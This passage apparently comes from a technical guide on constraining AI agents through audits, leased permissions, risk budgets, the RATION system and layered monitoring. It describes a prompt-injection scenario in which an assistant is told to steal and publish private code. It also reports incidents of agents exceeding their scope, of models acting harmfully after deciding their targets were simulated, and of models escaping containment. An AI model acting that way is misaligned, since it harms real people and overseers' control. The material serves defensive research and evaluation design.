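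That conclusion depends on the violator attacking only once. If a model can misuse the third action 100 times, leaving it unaudited is a serious mistake. The IAEA's manual analyses a game in which the thief can accumulate small amounts from many places, and the solution is almost the same as the one from applying the sampling formula to each group. For the two largest groups in its example, solving the game gives 479 and 477 checks, while the formula gives 470 and 475. A designer can set a minimum audit rate for each permission with the formula, then allocate any remaining audits with audit games.

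Blocki and colleagues also let the auditor choose a punishment, which has drawbacks such as a fearful workplace. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is to withdraw its permissions or shut it down, but the organisation then loses useful work. This may not deter a model whose aims are unknown, so the audit rate should be high enough that it doesn't rely on deterrence.

Relying on punishment can also weaken the auditing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies an older result, the paradox of penalties, to a model and its auditor. If the auditor hasn't committed to an audit rate, a harsher penalty gives it less reason to check, so it audits less and the model's rate of good behaviour stays the same. An organisation can avoid this by fixing the rate in advance and keeping to it even after months without a finding.

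Auditors also differ in what they can judge. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only certain targets. If only one accountant can assess supplier payments, hiring more programmers won't let the team audit more payments. The designer should therefore check the budget for each kind of expertise separately.

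Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, design audits for a large group of people who might make false claims, for example for welfare benefits, and plan for the worst way those people could respond. Under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing the mix of claims is no better than fixing them beforehand. But they assume that no single claimant can noticeably change the mix. A model running in thousands of sessions at once could, so the result may not apply to it.

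Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied a medical centre where staff opened records about 1.8 million times each working day, setting off more than 30,000 alerts. If auditors ranked alerts by potential harm, violators would know which types the auditors never reach. Yan and colleagues instead randomise the order in which auditors review the types of alert, and cap the time they spend on each type.

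They assume that violators won't flood the system with alerts to distract the auditors, because an employee who did so would lose more than they gained. An AI agent, however, can easily produce thousands of harmless but suspicious-looking actions. A fixed limit on how many actions of each kind it may take in a day would stop it from using up the audit budget in this way.

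## Granting extra permissions for a limited time

A permission limit that suits one task often blocks the next. In the GitHub example, a read-only token is enough to summarise the issues in repository D. If the owner then asks the assistant to repair the failing build in A, it needs permission to write code there, and the task after that may involve another repository. The owner could issue a new token for every task, which is slow, or issue one that covers everything and leave it in place.

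Teams in a hurry tend to grant broad permissions and leave them in place. Microsoft warns against giving an agent an administrator's role to get a trial project moving and then never reducing it. Temporary access with no expiry date also becomes permanent in practice.

With just-in-time permission, the agent normally holds a small set of permissions and receives more only when a task needs them, for a stated time. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity the same throughout and putting the time limit on the role, token or approval. The extra permissions then end automatically when the work is finished.

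### What should change with the task, and what shouldn't

Suppose the assistant needs to write to A for 20 minutes a day. A planted instruction could use a permanent grant at any of the day's 1,440 minutes, but with a lease it would have to reach the assistant during the 20 minutes when write access is active. The lease gives less protection against a model with harmful aims of its own, which could ask for write access or wait until it was granted for a legitimate repair.

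In June 2026, Kahn reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that Google DeepMind's head of security prefers permissions based on an agent's current task over those based on a job role.

Some permission limits should stay fixed whatever the task, with no way to raise them on request. A persuasive request can mislead whoever approves it, and several requests that are each reasonable can add up to a dangerous combination of permissions.

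The organisation still needs a way to decide how much extra access to allow between the baseline and the ceiling. One way, which researchers first developed for people, is to give each agent a budget and charge it for access.

### Charging people for access

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed how the military shares classified information. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the group found the rules so rigid that people were working around them, for example by under-classifying documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. JASON argued that the government should decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, and share information freely up to that level of risk. It rejected minimising risk as the aim because only stopping all work would bring the risk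 to zero.

JASON proposed measuring the risk in tokens. One token would represent the risk of giving an average person with Secret clearance electronic access to one document for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, and people who ran out would have to ask a manager. But as Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, the report gave no method for calculating how many tokens any other kind of access should require.

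Cheng and colleagues at IBM and the US Department of Defense defined the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. Their system allows any access with a risk below a soft boundary and refuses any with a risk above a higher, hard boundary. Between the two, it allows the access but charges the user for the amount by which the risk exceeds the soft boundary. If the boundaries were 10 and 50, the system would charge the user 15 units for an access with a risk of 25.

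Each user would have a line of risk credit, so the total risk from exceptional access couldn't exceed the sum of everyone's credit. Managers would periodically compare what users had achieved with the risk they had used. Cheng and colleagues also suggested a market in which users who didn't need their risk units could sell them to users who did. They accepted that the probabilities were guesses, but argued that every access policy is already a guess about how people will behave.

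Ordinary access doesn't use up any of the budget under this system, so the budget doesn't limit how much a user can misuse that access. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) therefore deducts from the budget for every access. Its main example is a hospital, where refusing a doctor's request can endanger a patient. It cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which staff made 17% of all accesses to patient records through an override meant for exceptions, which was too many for anyone to audit properly.

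In their model, the price of a task depends on the most harm its misuse could do. If each leaked record would do the hospital 2 units of harm, a query that returns up to 10 records costs 20 units, and one that returns up to 100 costs 200. The hospital sets each person's budget according to the work it expects them to do. Staff can also use permissions outside their role, but at a higher price. In one example, an intern with a budget of 200 units a week pays 35 for a task that would cost 7 within the right role. The price is infinite if the task would combine duties that the hospital wants to keep separate.

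A malicious employee, or an outsider who steals the employee's password, can then copy only as many records as the budget allows, even if the role permits more.

Researchers often named the burden on users as a drawback of these schemes, but nobody had measured it. Salim and colleagues had not yet tried their model on real users. They expected people to find it tiring to weigh the price of each access, and worried that some would save their budget for emergencies and not open records they needed. Others might rush to spend their budget before it expired. Administrators would also have to price every task. Hiding the prices and budgets from users would spare them these decisions but also remove their reason to choose the cheaper option.

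Few organisations adopted priced access. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary permissions may have worked well enough for people, who act fairly slowly and usually in good faith, and who can be deterred by the threat of punishment.

### How elastic least privilege works

Parkinson and colleagues revived the idea for AI agents in October 2026 under the name elastic least privilege. Software can show a model how much of its budget each option would use, without causing fatigue, and an agent's budget can refill every minute, so there is no end-of-period deadline for using it. But people were expected to save their budget partly because running out might lead to an audit, which doesn't deter an agent. The component that issues credentials therefore has to enforce the budget.

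The agent can request any permission inside its envelope, the outer boundary set by its owner. The issuer first checks the request against the ceiling and refuses anything the ceiling forbids, however much budget the agent has. If the request passes, the agent gets a lease that uses up budget at a set rate per minute. The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight. With the weights given earlier, 1 for reading and 3 for writing, a read lease can last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20.

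An extra permission ends early only if the agent releases it or the budget runs out. Releasing it stops the charge immediately. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every extra permission the agent holds.

The total price per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

with one term for each extra permission. Here *w* is the permission's weight, *s* depends on how close the session is to the ceiling, and *h* depends on how often the agent has been asking.

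To find *s*, the issuer looks at each forbidden combination and works out what share φ of its properties the session already has. It takes the largest share and sets

*s* = 1/(1 − φ)

The main forbidden combination in the GitHub example is untrusted input, sensitive data, and an external or state-changing channel. With one of these properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request. Because *s* multiplies the price of every extra permission the agent holds, a permission that brings the session closer to the ceiling also makes the others more expensive. An agent therefore can't pay less by building up a risky combination one request at a time.

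The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with each earlier request, including those the issuer refused. In the example, each request adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. A burst of requests therefore raises *h* quickly, whether it comes from a planted instruction or from an agent that keeps retrying after an error.

In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a request only if the current budget could cover ten minutes of spending at the new total rate. Otherwise it passes the request to the owner, who can approve a top-up. The agent can spend the top-up only on the approved permissions during the same task, and any unspent units expire with those permissions' leases.

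Parkinson and colleagues prove a limit on how much authority the agent can hold over time. Multiply each extra permission's weight by the number of minutes the agent holds it, and add up the results. Over any period of *t* minutes, this total is at most

*b* + *rt* + Δ

where *b* is the budget at the start, *r* is the refill per minute, and Δ is the sum of the approved top-ups. The proof is short. Only refills and top-ups add to the budget, and it can never fall below zero, so the agent can't spend more than this sum. Since *s* and *h* are never less than 1, each permission costs at least its weight for every minute the agent holds it.

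With the example's settings and no top-ups, the limit for an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900, enough for 15 full read leases if every multiplier were 1. Once an agent has read strangers' issues, access to private code uses up the limit at least three times as fast. The agent could therefore hold at most 300 repository-minutes of private code in that hour, such as five repositories for 60 minutes each.

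The limit holds whether or not the model responds to prices, as long as every route to the resources goes through the issuer. It also holds for any budget that charges at least the weight per minute. The multipliers only affect what the agent can get with that budget and how early a burst of requests reaches the owner.

### A build repair and a planted instruction

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the model with a short simulation. They chose the settings to make the model's behaviour easy to see, so the results are not evidence of how real agents would behave.

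At minute 40, the owner asks the assistant to repair the build in A. The assistant's baseline includes reading public issues, so the session already has untrusted input. Reading A's code uses 1.5 units a minute. Both reading and writing it would use 12, because writing to a public repository adds an external channel and raises *s* to 3.

The assistant starts with read access and takes six minutes to find the fault. At minute 46 it asks for write access, which brings the rate to about 14 units a minute, slightly more than 12 because this is its second request. It finishes at minute 52 and releases both permissions. The repair uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or about 93 units. If the assistant had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

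Most of the reduction comes from releasing the permissions early. If an assistant took both permissions at minute 40 and released them at minute 52, its total would be 144.

The 240-unit plan is still well within a budget of 600, so the assistant doesn't have to choose the plan that uses fewer units. Whether it does depends on whether models respond to stated costs. They seem to do so to some extent, since models in the labelling experiment described earlier chose over-privileged tools less often when the tools' descriptions included a cost.

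The second case is the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone plants an instruction in D's issues for the assistant to collect the owner's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the assistant asks for read access to one more private repository each minute. The total price rises from 3.5 units a minute for one repository to 49.3 for eight. At minute 96, the assistant also asks to open a pull request on D, where it could publish the code. The issuer refuses because the session already has untrusted input and sensitive data.

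At minute 100 the assistant asks for a ninth repository. By the model's formulas, about 450 units remain, but ten minutes at the new rate would use nearly 590. The issuer passes the request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it, so the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a task that only involves summarising public issues. The owner doesn't answer, and the request expires after 30 minutes. The budget runs out just after minute 110, and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories. It has held each for between 11 and 18 minutes, although the leases allowed 60.

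The ceiling prevented the disclosure, and would have done so even with an unlimited budget. The budget limited how many private repositories the assistant could access and for how long, and the owner got an alert when the budget ran short. These limits and the alert would matter if the assistant could send data out in a way the ceiling didn't cover, for example through a mislabelled tool.

### RATION: limits learned from past work

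Elastic least privilege charges an agent for the permissions it holds, whereas a system called RATION measures how the agent uses them. Du and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers published RATION in the same month.

Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and extracts any limits, such as the only person the agent may email, a $200 cap on each payment, or a maximum of three emails in total. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Records of harmless past runs in that category give RATION a list of the tools such tasks use and a normal range for three quantities: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the amount of text processed. The default threshold for each quantity is the 95th percentile, which only 5% of past runs exceeded.

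Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks a limit from the request or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would take one of the three quantities over its threshold, the software holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 20 calls would grow to 67 after three interventions. This suits an honest agent with an unusually long task, but an untrusted model could pass every threshold by continuing after each intervention. For such a model, the designer should add a maximum that never rises.

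Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks that measure how agents cope with prompt injection:

| Benchmark | Successful attacks without RATION | Successful attacks with RATION | Tasks completed under attack without RATION | Tasks completed under attack with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
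| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

When not under attack, agents completed about as many tasks with RATION as without it. The largest drop was from 68.3% to 63.3% on AgentDyn, well within the margin of error. Only one of the 13 other defences tested stopped more attacks on DTap. It removes tools that seem irrelevant to the task, which cut the attack success rate to 11.2% but also cut the share of tasks completed under attack to just 27.3%.

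Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, these alone reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds learned from past runs lowered it to 1.4%. On the telecoms part of DTap, the request's limits and the list of tools together reduced the rate from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the learned thresholds made no further difference. A designer with little time could therefore start with the limits the user has already stated.

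RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, the web address the user had named didn't exist, and unprotected agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by trying addresses the user hadn't mentioned. Agents with RATION never responded unsafely. However, two kinds of attack optimised against RATION succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of attempts on the telecoms tasks. Protecting the tools' descriptions from tampering reduced both rates to 1.2%.

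These tests assume that the model is honest but may be misled by outside text. A model with harmful aims could do damage within the normal number of calls. If the past runs came from the same model, it could also have made many unnecessary calls in them to raise the thresholds, so someone should check those runs before RATION learns from them.

### Where leases and budgets fall short

A budget limits how long an agent holds access, which is only loosely related to the harm it can do. With the settings in the GitHub example, an agent could open each private repository for ten seconds, copy data from it and release it. By the model's formulas, it could do this for all 48 repositories in eight minutes, using about 160 units. The ceiling would still block a pull request, but it would not stop the agent from reading every repository. Deducting a minimum number of units for each lease would make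 this use more of the budget, and a cap on the number of private repositories per session, similar to RATION's total limits, would prevent it.

Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model under an outsider's influence could use visible prices to find out which repositories are sensitive. Showing only broad price bands would reveal less.

Withdrawing a permission takes time. Some services store a copy of a token's rights and keep using it for a while after the rights change, and requests already under way will usually finish. During this delay, the agent can exceed its limit by whatever extra permissions it still holds. GitHub can give an app a token that expires after an hour, so a 20-minute write lease needs either a way to cancel the token early or a separate program that passes the agent's requests to GitHub and stops when the lease ends. Microsoft recommends practising the shutdown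 of an agent's identity as regularly as other features are tested. These drills could also measure the delay.

An agent that has run out of budget can't do legitimate work that needs extra permissions, so a planted instruction could block that work for a while by making the agent waste its units. This is safer than a leak, and an unexpectedly empty budget is a good reason to check the log. But if the budget runs out often, the owner may make it so large that it no longer restricts anything.

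The owner's approvals are the weakest part of the scheme, because people who see many requests tend to approve them by habit. If the owner had approved the request for 22 private repositories with the longest possible leases, the top-up would have been at least 22 × 3 × 60 = 3,960 units, more than six times the budget's capacity. The proven limit includes top-ups, so it would have risen by the same amount. An organisation can cap the top-ups that one person may approve in a day and require a second person to approve any beyond that.

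Combining requests gives the owner fewer decisions to make. Parkinson and colleagues recommend describing each request from the issuer's records rather than the agent's explanation, which a planted instruction could have shaped. They haven't yet tested whether owners then make better decisions.

The baseline can also change with use. If the assistant leases the same permission in most of its tasks, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. It also suggests removing permissions that the assistant no longer uses. A permission can be useful enough to lease often and still be unsafe to hold all the time. Several additions that each seem sensible could also together recreate the broad token that the owner was trying to avoid, so the owner should review the whole baseline whenever the system suggests an addition.

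## Specifying permissions in a red-team test and measuring what the limits add

When a designer changes an agent's permissions, the results of earlier tests may no longer apply. Suppose the adversarial model in a red-team test tries a hundred times to leak a private repository and always fails. The monitor might have caught every attempt, or the model's access token might not have covered private repositories, in which case the test gives no evidence about the monitor. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the test report lists the model's permissions.

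### What a test report should state

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told TechTarget that AI testing must cover an agent's network access, permissions, credentials, tools and external connections, as well as flaws in the underlying systems. A report also needs to describe where the model started, what it knew, how often it could try and which effects were real. For a test of the GitHub assistant on build repairs, the entries might look like this:

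| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read and change code, run tests, open pull requests |
| Credentials | One token for a test copy of repository A, which expires after 20 minutes |
| Network access | The test copy of A and nothing else |
| Starting access | A fresh workspace with no files from earlier runs |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | The model knows the permission rules and that a monitor reads each push, but not the monitor's instructions |
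| Number of attempts | 200 runs of up to two hours, with at most three proposals in each |
| Simulated effects | Pushes change only the test copy, and a program plays the part of its users |

The credentials entry should describe what the service actually accepts, as recorded in the inventory, since this may be more than the approved policy allows. The entry on attempts should include the time and money available for each attempt, and any runs that ended early. For example, if a model succeeded in all ten completed runs but another thirty crashed, the entry should include the thirty crashed runs.

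The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published this kind of detail in December 2026 about a test in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. A set-up error had given the models extra starting access. AISI stated that they began with network access but no domain credentials, and that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to alerts (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use, because it had switched off the models' own cyber safeguards (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

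A red-team result holds only for the permissions tested, because permissions work in combination. If an assistant passes every leak test and later gets a tool that contacts websites, it has a way to leak data that no tester tried. Removing a permission also changes the result, since it might stop a successful attack or only lead the model to choose a different one.

### A test with more access than its task needed

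AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 incident in which open internet access let agents in a simulated exercise take unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring hacking ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 of these unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

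No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to, and the sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems throughout. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open, partly so that agents could download tools for the task, and this also let them contact strangers. The agents' effective authority, in the sense used for the GitHub assistant, was far broader than the task required, and they could use the excess without bypassing any restriction.

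AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch this test in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

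The instructions contributed too. AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet this way, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. But some agents went beyond the scope even with correct instructions. A test report should still state whether the permitted actions are enough to complete the task. If they aren't, the test measures how the model responds to an impossible task, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary work.

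Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because some agents used material that an earlier one had left online. To count attempts properly, testers need to start each run from a clean state and remove any place where one run can leave something for the next.

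AISI drew three lessons for itself and other evaluators:

- **Tighter controls on internet access.** AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and is now building them into its cyber ranges. Staff must justify internet access each time, where before it was the default.
- **Real-time monitoring.** The monitoring should watch an evaluation as it runs, and flag or block actions outside its scope.
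- **Reassessing evaluation design.** Evaluators should assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could go. They should also check that it can solve the task by the intended route.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

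Australia's cyber security agency gives similar advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and giving the agent short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. It also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Comparing four conditions

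To measure how much protection the permission limits add, testers need to run the same tasks under four conditions: with neither the limits nor the monitor, with only the limits, with only the monitor, and with both. Testing only the complete system can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the monitor. Testers should run the tasks with neither protection entirely on simulated resources, because nothing would stop a harmful action.

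The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the GitHub assistant could do three kinds of harm: leak the private repositories (100 units of harm), put a deliberate flaw in A's code (40 units) or post a misleading comment (10 units). The monitor misses 5% of the leaks, 10% of the flaws and 20% of the comments.

The expected harm of an attempt is the harm it would do multiplied by the chance that it gets through. If *h* is the harm and *m* the miss rate, the worst expected harm is

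*W* = max(*m*₁*h*₁, *m*₂*h*₂, …)

with one term for each harmful action the limits allow. Without a monitor, every *m* is 1. Taking the maximum assumes that the model knows the miss rates and chooses the action that is worst for the organisation. This is a sensible assumption for an untrusted model, since nobody knows what it would choose.

With neither layer, the worst choice is a leak, with an expected harm of 100. With the monitor alone, a leak is still the worst choice, with an expected harm of 5, compared with 4 for a flaw and 2 for a comment. If the limits block code changes and access to private repositories, only comments remain, with an expected harm of 10 without the monitor and 2 with it.

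| What the limits bar | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5 |
| Private repositories | 40 | 4 |
| Private repositories and code changes | 10 | 2 |

The middle row shows a weaker limit, which bars only the largest harm. It reduces the worst case from 100 to 40 without the monitor, but only from 5 to 4 with it, because a flaw in the code, though less harmful than a leak, gets past the monitor twice as often.

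If the miss rates stay the same, removing options can't raise the worst case, because the model is choosing from a shorter version of the same list. But the worst case may fall only slightly. How much a limit adds to a monitor depends on the best option the model has left.

The layers need to be tested together, because multiplying their separate results can give the wrong figure. The monitor alone cuts the worst case from 100 to 5, and the stronger limits alone cut it to 10. Multiplying these reductions would give 0.5 for both together, but the true figure is 2, because the monitor is best at catching leaks, which the limits also prevent, and worst at catching comments, which the limits allow. Limits add most when they remove the actions that the monitor is bad at catching. If the miss rates were reversed, to 20% for leaks and 5% for comments, the monitor alone would give 20 and both layers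 together 0.5, whereas multiplying would give 2.

Testers should report the largest possible harm as well as the expected harm. With the monitor alone, the model has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm. With both layers, it has a 20% chance of doing 10 units, so the model succeeds in doing harm four times as often, but the harm can never be as bad as a leak.

The gap between the arrangements also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a run ends when a harmful action succeeds, and the monitor's mistakes are independent. Over ten attempts, the worst expected harm rises from 5 to about 40 with the monitor alone, but only from 2 to about 9 with both layers. With more attempts, these figures approach the unmonitored values, which are 100 without the limits and 10 with them. A single-attempt test would therefore understate how much the limits reduce harm from an agent that can keep trying.

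If the monitor fails completely, perhaps because an update broke it, the worst expected harm is 100 without limits and 10 with the stronger limits. This may be the best reason to keep limits that barely improve test results when the monitor is working.

### How many trials the comparison needs

Small improvements are hard to measure. Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each kind of harm and the monitor misses 5 leaks, 10 flaws and 20 comments, exactly as expected. The 95% confidence interval for the expected harm would be about 2.2 to 11.2 for a leak and 2.2 to 7.0 for a flaw. The test therefore couldn't show that barring private repositories had improved on the monitor at all.

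Testers need fewer trials to check the limits themselves, because a limit works the same way each time. If GitHub denies a token access to a private repository once, repeating the request 99 times adds little. It is more useful to test every operation, every repository and every route by which the agent could make the request.

Testers should also let the adversarial model plan separately for each condition. If they reuse attacks from the monitor-only condition, every attack that needs a private repository will fail under the limits. The combined system will then look almost perfect, even though nobody has seriously tried to get a misleading comment past the monitor.

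### When the miss rates change

The comparison so far holds the miss rates fixed, but limits can change them. The rates may fall, since a monitor's owner can give it more specific instructions when it has fewer kinds of action to judge. They could also rise if a model that can't leak anything puts all its effort into disguising flaws in code, or if the organisation decides that the limits let it use a cheaper monitor.

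Under the weaker limit, a small rise in the monitor's miss rate could cancel the benefit. Flaws in code are still the worst option, with an expected harm of 40 × 10% = 4. If the miss rate for flaws rose above 12.5%, the expected harm would exceed 5, and the monitored system would do worse than it did without the limit. Under the stronger limits, the miss rate for comments would have to rise from 20% to over 50% to have the same effect. Even if the monitor missed every comment, the expected harm would be 10.

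Testers should measure error rates separately for each kind of action. Auto mode's classifier, for example, missed 17% of overeager actions but only 5.7% of attempted leaks. A single average would depend on the mix of actions in the test, and permission limits change that mix.

### When the limits or several layers fail

The calculation also assumes that the limits always work. Suppose they fail in 10% of sessions, and that the model can find out by trying a barred action, then fall back on an allowed one. With the stronger limits alone, the worst expected harm becomes

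0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19

which is nearly twice the original figure. With the monitor as well, it rises only from 2 to 2.3, since the monitor still catches most leaks when the limits fail. Oversight therefore protects against mistakes in the limits, just as limits protect against a broken monitor.

This mutual protection disappears if one fault can disable both layers. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail once in 10,000 sessions, and the worst expected harm is about 2.1. If the failures always have the same cause, both layers fail once in 100 sessions, and the worst expected harm is about 3.0. Expected harm rises by less than half, but a session with no protection becomes a hundred times more likely.

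In the GitHub example, a single gateway might check the assistant's permissions and also pass its requests to the monitor. An assistant that found a way round the gateway would avoid both the permission check and the monitor. The ceiling and the monitor could also both fail if they rely on a label that wrongly marks a tool as unable to send data out.

Organisations that seem to take separate precautions can share a point of failure too, because a mistake in one supplier's network can affect them all. The consultancy Sibenco notes that incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and a second one at OpenAI, all arose in the test environment of one outside firm, Irregular. Centers (2026) reports in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* that some of the firm's simulated networks were connected to the real internet.

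A mistaken expectation can also weaken several layers at once. AISI didn't expect agents to use their internet access against real people. It judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and was slow to revisit the judgement as capabilities advanced. The same expectation probably made purpose-built monitoring seem unnecessary. The general security monitoring and the caution of people outside AISI did help, and neither depended on that expectation.

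In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, earlier tests at Anthropic and Meta had been accidentally connected to the internet, and AISI had opened its connection on purpose. Martin considered the lack of monitoring their common failure.

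To find shared points of failure, testers can switch off one component at a time and see which protections stop working. The components to test include the monitor, the credential issuer, the log and any administrator's account that can change more than one of them. Testers should also check what happens to pending actions. If the monitor stops responding, actions that need its approval should wait, so that the fault delays work but doesn't leave the agent unwatched. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, which can also show whether the shutdown depends on the system it is meant to stop.

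### Applying a permissive test to a stricter deployment

Testers often give a model more access than it will have in use, to find out the most it can do. The result can serve as an upper bound for a stricter deployment only if the test allowed everything that the deployment allows. The deployment must also use the same monitor, with the same information, and give the model no more attempts, time or knowledge of the safeguards than it had in the test. Finally, the testers must have found the worst available action, or something close to it.

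In the worked example, a thorough test with the monitor alone would give a worst expected harm of 5. If the company then bars private repositories, the figure can't rise above 5 as long as the other conditions hold, but the test may not show how far it falls. Testers concentrate on the most damaging attack, and might make 95 attempts to leak code and only 5 to post a misleading comment. If the monitor misses 20% of such comments, there is about a one-in-three chance that it would catch all five. The company might then conclude that the monitor never misses misleading comments, even though they could be the only harm still possible in its stricter deployment.

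An attack that succeeds in a test can work in the deployment only if the deployment permits every step. Testers can use the log to list the permissions the attack needed and compare them with the deployment's. If one is missing, that attack won't work, but testers should still let the model look for another route under the stricter limits. When a test with strict limits finds no successful attack, that is even weaker evidence about a deployment with looser limits, because the model could not use the additional permissions during the test.

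Test results can also fail to carry over because a model behaves differently when it thinks its situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead with actions that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

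The opposite error is also possible, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. A monitor's measured performance is therefore less certain, because it depends on which actions the model chooses and how it disguises them. Evidence about permission limits is less sensitive to this problem, because a resource that rejects a token does so whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

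After the summer's incidents, security specialists began to debate how realistic tests should be. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a possible move towards giving test environments controlled internet access, after technology firms had kept them isolated for a generation. In The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), security firms argue that measuring what a model can do requires realistic conditions. They have a point, since a sealed test may miss attacks that depend on outside tools or information, but including those resources doesn't require access to the whole internet.

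AISI's case suggests a compromise in which the model keeps broad permissions, but only over simulated resources. Testers can copy any tools that agents need into the sandbox beforehand, or offer a read-only store of them. The store should be read-only because agents can use a shared service to communicate, as Scientific American reports they did at OpenAI through an internal store of software packages. Testers can then simulate the people and websites that the task involves.

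### Counting what is still possible

A run without harmful actions doesn't show that the limits worked, because the agent may have had dangerous permissions and not used them. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned actions, but the test left internet access open by design. If an agent misuses such access in one run in five, a test of ten runs has an 11% chance of finding no misuse. If it does so in one run in 35, the chance is 75%.

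Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that tests should examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behaviour. They also recommend recording blocked attempts separately from violations that went ahead, and counting permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected. For the GitHub assistant on the task of summarising issues in D, the categories would be:

| Outcome | Example | What it tells the designer |
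|---|---|---|
| Authorised action allowed | Reading an issue in D | The limits leave room for the task |
| Authorised action refused | A rule blocks a long issue in D by mistake | The limits or the monitor cost useful work |
| Unauthorised attempt refused | GitHub rejects a request for private code | The safeguards stopped a real attempt |
| Unauthorised action carried out | The assistant opens a pull request | The safeguards failed |
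| Unauthorised action possible but not attempted | The token would have allowed a pull request | The permissions are too broad |

The last category is the easiest to miss because it leaves no trace in the log of a run. Testers can find these cases outside the task, without the model. A script can use the agent's own credentials to try each operation in the inventory on dummy resources and record which ones the service accepts.

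The result is the number of unauthorised effects that are still possible. With the classic token described earlier, the assistant could have had up to 800 combinations of a write tool and a repository, none of which it needed. With a read-only token, it should have no such combinations. A designer can use this count to compare the two tokens even if the assistant behaved perfectly with both.

Testers need to describe severity alongside the count, because removing 700 harmless combinations would do little for safety if the remaining 100 included publishing private code. A request that the service refuses today might also succeed when circumstances change. Zhou and Zhang suggest that test environments deliberately introduce delayed responses, simultaneous requests and withdrawn approvals, because an ordinary successful run may never involve them. For example, testers could withdraw the assistant's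 write lease while a push is waiting, then check whether the push still goes through.

### Measuring lost usefulness

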